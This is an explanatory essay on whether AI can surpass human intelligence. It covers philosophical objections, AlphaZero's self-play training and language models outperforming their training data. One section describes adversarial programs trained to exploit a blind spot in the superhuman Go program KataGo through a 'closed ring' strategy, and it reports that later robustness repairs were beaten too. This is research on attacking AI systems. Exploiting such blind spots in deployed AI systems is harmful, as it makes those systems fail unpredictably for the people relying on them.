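After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. It works for a coin with any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. A person is more general still, because anyone who sees HTTHTTHTTHTT will expect heads next, while Laplace's rule gives heads only 5/14, or about 36%. All these methods would be equally useless if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, because then even a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next toss. The theorem's average likewise gives every problem equal weight. But our world has regularities, and some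 minds are better than others at finding them.

The claim that people are specialists doesn't support a human ceiling. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper argues that people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. It calls for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important and can also do what people can't. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has answered similar arguments by calling brains "extremely general". But if people do have large blind spots, a machine could surpass us by not sharing them.

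Chollet also argued that if brainpower mattered so much, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and take over the world. MIRI replied that all humans have nearly the same brain. Suppose a complex new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. So a complex ability is normally present in almost everyone, and the differences between people are small compared with those possible between minds. Judging the limits of intelligence by exceptional people would be like wrongly concluding that no primate can build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzees don't.

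The essay's other main point is that most human intelligence lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, a 2026 article in The Conversation, makes a similar case. It cites research in which groups outperform even their best members, and contrasts them with AI systems that work "in isolation". That contrast is out of date, since developers already run groups of AI systems that divide up a task. The research supports comparing machines with groups, as Genewein and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that human groups are unbeatable. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players.

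In 2017, Chollet thought civilisation might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any single person. But he denied that such a brain could then design better ones by itself, because other parts of the system would hold it back. His argument is about the speed of progress rather than a human ceiling. Yudkowsky grants that there would be bottlenecks, but asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster. Progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still be an enormous change.

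Chollet took the same position in a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said bottlenecks usually prevent an explosion. His laboratory, Ndea, aims to speed up science by building AI as inventive as human programmers, according to The Decoder. But a recent post of his, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, comes closer to a human ceiling than the essay did. In it, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations. Such a ratio has a best possible value, and improving it is like making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. As Towell presents the view, people are already close to the best value, and tools such as notebooks and databases can give us most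 of a machine's other advantages.

Towell objects that although a notebook can store 500 variables, its owner still has to think about how they relate a few at a time. He gives the example of AlphaFold: biologists with computers worked on protein shapes for decades, but the problem stayed unsolved until a neural network could process the interactions across a whole protein at once. This is a good objection, although Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of our tools, because people built it. The claim that people are near the best value is harder to assess. AIXI, the ideal agent from Legg and Hutter's theory, learns from data as efficiently as possible on average, but no computer can run it. Nobody knows how close a physical machine could get to that ideal, or how close people are now.

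### Kelly's objection to the ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that the idea of "smarter than humans" is confused, because minds consist of many abilities and can't be placed on a single ladder with mice below us and superintelligent machines above. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything won't do each thing as well as a specialist. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a similar view of current AI, which can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

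Kelly is right that there may be no single scale of intelligence, but a machine that did better than people at every important kind of thinking would still surpass us. Similarly, a suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is bigger, even though size has three dimensions.

Kelly doubts that any one machine will surpass people at every kind of thinking, and compares thinking with physical work. Machines as a class are stronger, faster and more precise than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The comparison may not hold for software. It's hard to build a crane that is also a sewing machine, but one program can easily call on another, so a system that includes a chess program doesn't have to be worse at anything else. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed, and engineers can add hardware to a computer system for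 each new ability, which they can't do with a brain.

He also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He reasons that intelligence probably has a limit because every physical quantity he can think of has one. This supports a limit somewhere, but his own examples count against putting it at the human level, at least in arithmetic and memory, where he says calculators and search engines already exceed us.

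Kelly and Deutsch disagree about universal computation. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if you ignore limits on time and memory, and every real mind has such limits. He infers that a machine will think in a very human way only if it is made of something like brain tissue. Silicon machines would then think differently from us, but Kelly regards this difference as their main strength, so it is hardly a reason for them to stay below us.

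### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Another argument comes from mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of rules for arithmetic is consistent and a machine could check its proofs, it cannot prove every truth about whole numbers. The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), concluded from this that human minds can do something no machine can.

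1. A machine that proves theorems follows fixed rules. It therefore amounts to a formal system, $F$, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them.
2. Suppose that $F$ includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's method then gives us a statement about whole numbers, $G$, that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it.
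3. $F$ can't prove $G$. If it did, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which amounts to proving that $G$ is false, and $F$ would be inconsistent.
4. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that $G$ is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so the human mind isn't a machine.

The main problem is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. To know that $G$ is true, she would have to know that $F$ is consistent. She might know this for a simple system, but she probably couldn't if $F$ were complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician can do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument.

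Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and the theorem puts no such restriction on a machine that sometimes proves falsehoods. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted all machines at once. For example, adding $G$ to the axioms of $F$ gives a second machine that proves $G$ immediately, although there is another statement it can't prove.

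People seem to have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it's true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. We wouldn't conclude from this that he is less intelligent than they are.

Even if a version of the argument were sound, a machine that could never establish certain special statements might still outdo whole research fields at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention Penrose's later proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics, which might not be computable. But if brains use such physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too.

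### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), offer a proof that is about learning. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method she likes and has perfect data about human behaviour. The method receives examples from a probability distribution $D$, which describes how often various situations and behaviours occur. It then has to find a program $A$, within a fixed limit on size, that responds appropriately slightly more often than chance would:

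$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B_s$ is the set of appropriate behaviours in it, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin above that chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Such a method could also quickly solve a huge class of other problems, called NP, whose solutions are easy to check but often seem very hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can produce human-like thinking by learning from data in any practical amount of time.

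The proof assumes that $D$ could be any distribution. Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that human behaviour is a particular distribution, which may have a structure that makes it far easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, delivery companies routinely plan good routes, although nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route in every case.

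Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that it is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for the particular learning system, because every system learns some patterns more easily than others, and those may be the patterns in human behaviour.

Unless somebody overcomes these obstacles, the theorem gives us little reason to expect that machine learning will fail. Children, after all, learn to behave like people from data that is far from perfect. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution prepares a child's brain for the task, but then engineers might be able to prepare a network for it too. A machine could also surpass us at most tasks without behaving like a human.

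### What machines gain from computing power, and what limits every mind

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve:

- Speed: a language model can take in several books within seconds, and more computing power lets a system work through more steps, or more possibilities at once, in the same time.
- Memory: a system can keep far more information in view than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
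- Copying: anyone with the files can copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or move it to a better computer.
- Shared experience: many copies can work at the same time and pool what they learn. If the copies are identical, a training program can even average the changes to their weights.

Copying can quickly give one program roughly what another has learned, while a surgeon can't pass on thirty years of experience to a student in an afternoon. But a system that only has records of what others did may not learn to make good decisions itself.

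The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks the slowness of human communication may be useful, because it forces people to form deep, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine with much faster connections might never need such abstractions, and so might not develop them. Models trained on human writing seem to learn some of them, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether they learn enough.

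They also list limits that apply to any intelligence, some of them physical. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second are probably enough to do what the brain does. One operation can erase many bits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the first is almost seven million times the second, which suggests that brains are far from this limit.

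Other limits come from mathematics. Gödel's theorem applies to a superintelligence as well, and some problems would take even the fastest possible computer far too long. But many of these results concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do much better in practice.

The limit that would matter most day to day is probably that the world runs at its own pace. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Cells take time to grow, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Suppose a fraction $w$ of a project consists of waiting for experiments, and the thinking in the rest of it runs $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

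$$\frac{1}{w + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

The researcher who runs 50 times faster could finish a ten-year project in ten weeks if none of it was waiting. If a fifth of the ten years was waiting, the project would still take about two years and two months, which is less than five times faster. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would take two years. Better thinking could shorten the wait by choosing fewer and better experiments, but it couldn't remove the wait entirely.

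Human researchers have to wait for the same experiments, so this limit narrows a machine's lead but does not reverse it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They expect the level it reaches to depend on how far computing power can grow and how quickly the returns from it diminish.

Greater intelligence might achieve less than people expect. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economist Noah Smith says he thinks machines are already smarter than we are, but observes that daily life has hardly changed. Some of the writers he discusses blame bottlenecks such as governance, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If it does, a machine could think far better than any person and accomplish only a little more.

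## Chess and Go: built skill and learned skill

People have not reached the limit of possible skill in chess or Go. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go professionals in 2016. Engineers have built programs that surpass the best players in two very different ways. Deep Blue calculated possible moves and judged the resulting positions by criteria that people had written. AlphaZero, a later program, started with little more than the rules and learned by playing against itself.

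### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program can't follow every possible game to its end, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates who would be better off. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, with positive numbers good for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | What White can count on |
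|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Move A could lead to the best of the four positions, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −2, so the program plays B. A deeper search also works backwards from the last positions it reaches, and assumes at each step that the player to move will choose the best move.

If each position has about 35 legal moves, looking ahead four moves (two by each side) produces about 1.5 million positions, and looking ahead eight produces over two trillion. Programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. Once the program has scored B at +1, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −2, because Black's other reply can't make A any better for White. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would have to score only about 3 million of the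 two trillion positions, and it would still choose the same move.

The scores come from a rule that people write. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual form, which is a sum:

$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Each $\phi_i(s)$ measures one feature of the position $s$, such as how many extra pawns White has or how exposed a king is, and $w_i$ is how much that feature counts. Deep Blue's designers tried to include every such feature they could find in chess books, and added others to address known weaknesses of computers. They built the scoring into 480 special chips, which together examined about 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the rate for Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at two a second. Deep Blue won their six-game match in May 1997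 by 3½ points to 2½.

Deep Blue evolved only in the sense that bicycles have, through people improving on earlier designs. Members of its team had built a series of weaker machines, one of which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Deep Blue did not learn as it played, so any improvement had to come from its engineers. They supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov themselves. This supports Turing's reply to Lovelace's objection that machines can only do what we tell them to do.

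The match was close even though Deep Blue examined 100 million times as many positions as Kasparov. He must have been far better at choosing which ones to think about.

### Learning by self-play

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Go has far more legal moves than chess, and the value of a stone depends on the whole position around it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist managed to write good scoring rules for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned from a database of games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. By 2017 it had won 100 games to 0 against the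 version that played Lee.

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. It learns by repeating the following loop.

1. A neural network with random weights takes in a position. It produces a probability for each move, which serves as a suggestion of what to try, and a value between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win).
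2. A search then explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or have had few tries. The share of tries that each move ends up with gives a new set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
3. The program uses these improved probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
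4. A training program adjusts the weights so that the network's values come closer to the actual result and its suggestions come closer to those of the search.
5. The program plays more games with the new weights.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice works and uses 60 of its 100 tries on it. Training then moves the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. When a similar position comes up later, the network will suggest the sacrifice at once, and the search can use its time to look further ahead.

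For each position, training tries to make the following quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the value the network predicted. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the first term is $(-1-0.4)^2 = 1.96$. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ match the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term discourages very large weights $\theta$, and $c$ sets how strongly.

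When a program learns only from games against itself, the results help keep it from becoming more confident in its own mistakes, because they come from the rules and not from the network. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas a beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little. Turing worried that rewards and punishments give a pupil little information. Self-play largely avoids this problem because, although each game has only one result, the search gives the network better suggestions than its own for every move.

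Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with nearly the same settings. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours. In shogi it overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and in Go it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the practice games, and four hours of that practice would have taken a single chip more than two years.

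The fully trained programs then played 100-game matches. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. Each program had one minute per move, so neither side could save time for difficult positions, and Stockfish might have done somewhat better under other conditions. AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve openings people play most often without being shown any.

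### In what sense AlphaZero evolved

AlphaZero also came from people redesigning earlier systems, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, but it learned most of its skill in training. Its architecture, search method and training rule stayed the same while its play went from random to superhuman, so a machine doesn't need to change its own design to surpass humans at a game.

There was no competition among many variants either. AlphaGo Zero used a little selection, because a newly trained version took over generating the practice games only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best version so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept adjusting one network. It still reached a superhuman level, which suggests that selection wasn't essential to AlphaGo Zero either.

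AlphaZero's weights stop changing when training ends, so it learns nothing from its later matches. It also doesn't improve the method for training its successors, which remains the one people wrote.

### The Bitter Lesson

Chess and Go are among the main examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know about a problem because it helps in the short term and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and a much faster computer. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving as computing power grows. He would rather have machines that can discover things as we do than machines that contain what we have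 already discovered.

Sutton says chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding were dismayed when Deep Blue won through massive search. They objected that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but this effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale.

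Deep Blue is an awkward example for the argument. It won with more search than its rivals, but its scoring rules were full of knowledge from chess books. AlphaZero fits much better, because it had no such scoring rules and beat a program that specialists had refined for years.

An important reply is that search succeeded in Go only once it had good learned guidance. In the match with Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero did better because its network directed the search towards promising moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, can compete with top professionals even when it plays the moves its network suggests without any search.

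Sutton largely accepts this. He writes that learning to judge positions through self-play was also important in Go, and he counts learning as another way to use a lot of computation. So the reply is a better objection to the slogan that more computing power is enough than to his essay.

KataGo is a harder case for Sutton. It uses a version of AlphaZero's loop, but its developer added many improvements, including some specific to Go. For example, one input marks stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, a long zigzag chase that every beginner learns about. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo's changes made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs. Even if such knowledge helps only until computers get faster, as Sutton could answer, a saving of this size can determine whether a project is affordable at all.

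People also chose AlphaZero's learning method and designed its network. Silver and colleagues note that the design suited Go especially well because it applies the same calculation at every point on the board, and the rules of Go are also the same at every point. It suited chess less well, because a pawn's possible moves depend on which row it is in, but AlphaZero won at chess too. So the general method did not need a perfect fit between the network and the game. People now had to supply knowledge of how to make a machine learn, rather than knowledge of the game.

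### What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

A program could surpass people just by calculating more, or by using ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that go with a particular plan, and called each pattern a concept. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something that it had learned late. They then filtered the concepts in two ways:

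- A concept had to be teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose other moves, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it did better on new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- A concept had to be new. They tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could describe it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

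Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both tests. Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to that square. This led to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's advanced pawn was now a target. The grandmaster called this "clever". Players already knew the trick of provoking a pawn, but one of AlphaZero's follow-ups included a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage,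 which is very rare in human play. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, and so overlook them elsewhere.

The sample was small. The design implies that three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The final puzzles may have been easier, and because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, the players might partly have learned to guess which moves AlphaZero would choose. On the other hand, they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a failure.

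The study is decent evidence that AlphaZero's skill includes some ideas, or at least combinations of ideas, that strong players didn't know but could learn. It doesn't show how much of the skill consists of such ideas, because Schut and colleagues deliberately picked teachable concepts.

Go professionals have tried something similar on a much larger scale by training with AI programs for a decade. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Many experts had thought he would do well to win even once. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, thought that winning would have been difficult even with three stones if people hadn't spent those ten years learning from AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go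 match* reports that in the second game Shin played more than 50 moves without error in a type of opening sequence that AI programs had introduced.

But the conditions favoured him. The head start was worth about 18 points. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he calls it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. People have learned a great deal from the machines but are still well behind them.

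### A strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo has a weakness that Shin did not need to exploit. Wang and colleagues found it by training another program, called an adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary played all its training games against KataGo instead of against itself, and its search could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

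The adversary plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounding the ring from outside. The ring can be captured like any other group, but KataGo treats it as safe until it is too late to save. An expert Go player on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top online program. People can easily defend against the method, and even a novice can learn how.

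KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by starting a small fraction of the practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- Practice with rings: the repaired KataGo reliably beat the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat it again. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used about a thousand times the search it needs to be superhuman. Another discovered a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
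- Repeated attack and defence: they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of its games with less than 5% of the defender's training computation. When KataGo searched eight times as much, however, this adversary won only 4%.
- A different architecture: they built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models. An adversary with the ring strategy won 78% of its games against it.

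The repairs stop known attacks and make new ones harder to find. But after each repair, somebody could still train a program that made KataGo lose in a way that a beginner wouldn't.

Because the new architecture failed, self-play is a likely cause. KataGo practises against an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side targets the ring and the mistake rarely leads to a loss. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that use a wider variety of strategies, which would add some of the diversity that natural selection acts on. They also suggest updating the program while it plays. Without such updates, the network can keep losing to the same trick, whereas a person would look for what went wrong after the second loss.

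KataGo is still superhuman at Go in the usual sense, since no professional can beat it in ordinary play on even terms. But "superhuman" describes its usual performance, and it can still play worse than a beginner in some particular kind of position. Learning after release may therefore matter more for reliability than for peak skill.

### What games supply that most tasks lack

AlphaZero learned chess without lessons, by practising in a perfect simulation of the game that people could supply. The rules of chess fit into a short program that determines exactly which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. The computer can then start another game immediately, using almost no resources. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or nearly three billion in all.

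In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) takes Sutton's lesson seriously but asks which problems are similar enough to those that search and learning have already solved for the lesson to apply. Chess and Go suit these methods about as well as any problem does. A chess program that had only records of human games and no practice of its own would need some other way to surpass the players it learned from.

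Genewein and colleagues think AI developers might overcome a shortage of good training data by letting systems learn from their own activity, in simulations and in the real world. This generalizes the main idea of self-play. But a simulation of a hospital or an economy leaves things out, and a system that practises in it may become very good at exploiting those omissions. Practice in the real world is slow, and mistakes can harm people. A doctor can't try ten treatments on the same patient and undo each one before trying the next.

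There must also be an evaluator to decide what counts as winning. In Go this takes a few lines of code, but five years after a government changes its schools, people may still disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

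## Language models: exceeding the people who wrote the text

A base language model learns to predict what people wrote next, mistakes included, and can't practise as AlphaZero did. A model that copies one careful writer would stop at roughly that writer's level even with perfect training, but one that copies many people can do better than any of them.

### A chess model that outplays its teachers

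*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can outperform the people they copy. It used chess, where ratings make the two easy to compare. The researchers took games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and wrote each as a line of text, with the moves in order and the result at the end. They then trained small language models to predict the next character. The models were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

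Three models trained only on chess games, the first on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The first model reached a rating of about 1450 and the second about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players whose games it trained on. By the usual rating formula, a player who is 450 points stronger than another scores about 93% against them, so the first model was far better than any player in its training data.

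The two successful models beat their teachers only at a low temperature. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and the temperature setting controls how a program picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks in proportion to the probabilities, so it chooses a move with a probability of 10% one time in ten. Lower temperatures favour the most likely continuation, and near zero the program picks it almost every time.

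### Why the commonest move is often the best

Suppose that many weak players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time, and their errors scatter evenly over six other moves, 10% each. A model that has learned these habits perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40%. If $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$, the usual formula for the chance of playing it at temperature $\tau$ is

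$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each other move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The weights are the same in every row. At a temperature of 1, the model copies a random member of the crowd, and near zero it plays the crowd's most common move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model like this can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if all the teachers face the same positions equally often, because its average result is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. They also prove that the model can beat its best teacher at low temperatures. This is possible even with a single teacher who usually plays well but sometimes slips at random, because the mistakes are spread across different moves while the good move recurs.

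In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by over five points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

Voting fails when many players make the same error. In a position with a trap, 40% of the players might again find the best move, while 50% grab a pawn that loses the game and 10% play something else. Copying a random player would still find the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model would grab the pawn every time, making it worse in this position than the average player it learned from. If a fifth of all positions were like this and the rest were like the first one, the low-temperature model would still find the best move 80% of the time overall.

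Shared errors may also be why the third model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They found that moves varied less in the stronger group's games, as this explanation predicts. But they could measure this only in positions that came up over a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

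Simply repeating this method won't keep producing better models. At a temperature near zero, a model plays almost the same move every time in a given position, so its games would contain few scattered errors for a second model to cancel out. Genewein and colleagues report some evidence that when models are naively and repeatedly trained on their own output, their performance plateaus or even deteriorates. They think developers might avoid this by using extra computation to improve a model's answers and training the next model on those, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search.

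Zhang and colleagues say their models remove errors, but they acknowledge that the experiment gives no evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't have devised. In the example above, the best move was already the most popular one. A vote is also unlikely to beat someone far better than the voters, as Kasparov's win against the online crowd showed.

### Combining what many people know

The people a language model learns from know different things and make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish three ways a model can exceed its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about invented people and places, so the model couldn't have already learned the facts.

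Removing scattered errors worked here too. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the trained model answered over 80% of the questions correctly.

The second way is to rely on people who know the subject, which can correct errors that most people share. Suppose that 90 people in 100 believe a myth about inheritance law, and the other ten are lawyers who know the correct answer. If everyone comments once, the myth outnumbers the correct answer by 90 to 10. But if each lawyer comments 20 times, the correct answer outnumbers the myth by 200 to 90. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. In practice, people don't always write mostly about what they know, and those who believe a popular myth can write a lot about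 it.

The third way is to combine facts that no single source has together. If one expert knows who composed a song and another knows where that composer was born, a model that learned from both could say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues first taught a model the form of such questions with 80,000 examples that one expert could answer alone. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts. Crude shortcuts, such as guessing the most common place in answers of that kind, were right 20% of the time. The model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them. When it wrote down the composer's name before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60%.

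A model that only imitates can exceed each individual source in both accuracy and range. A chatbot can discuss law, cryptography and Dostoevsky equally well, which no lawyer or cryptographer can do. But a lawyer, a cryptographer and a literary scholar together have the same range, and Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat much larger groups. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which would mean doing something that none of the sources could do, even together.

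Another argument that prediction needn't stop at the writers' level is Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2023, that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it did. Suppose a page prints a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the number first has to factor it to predict the rest reliably, which is much harder. The argument is sound, but it concerns what perfect prediction would require. A real model may get the factors wrong, which would barely lower its average score.

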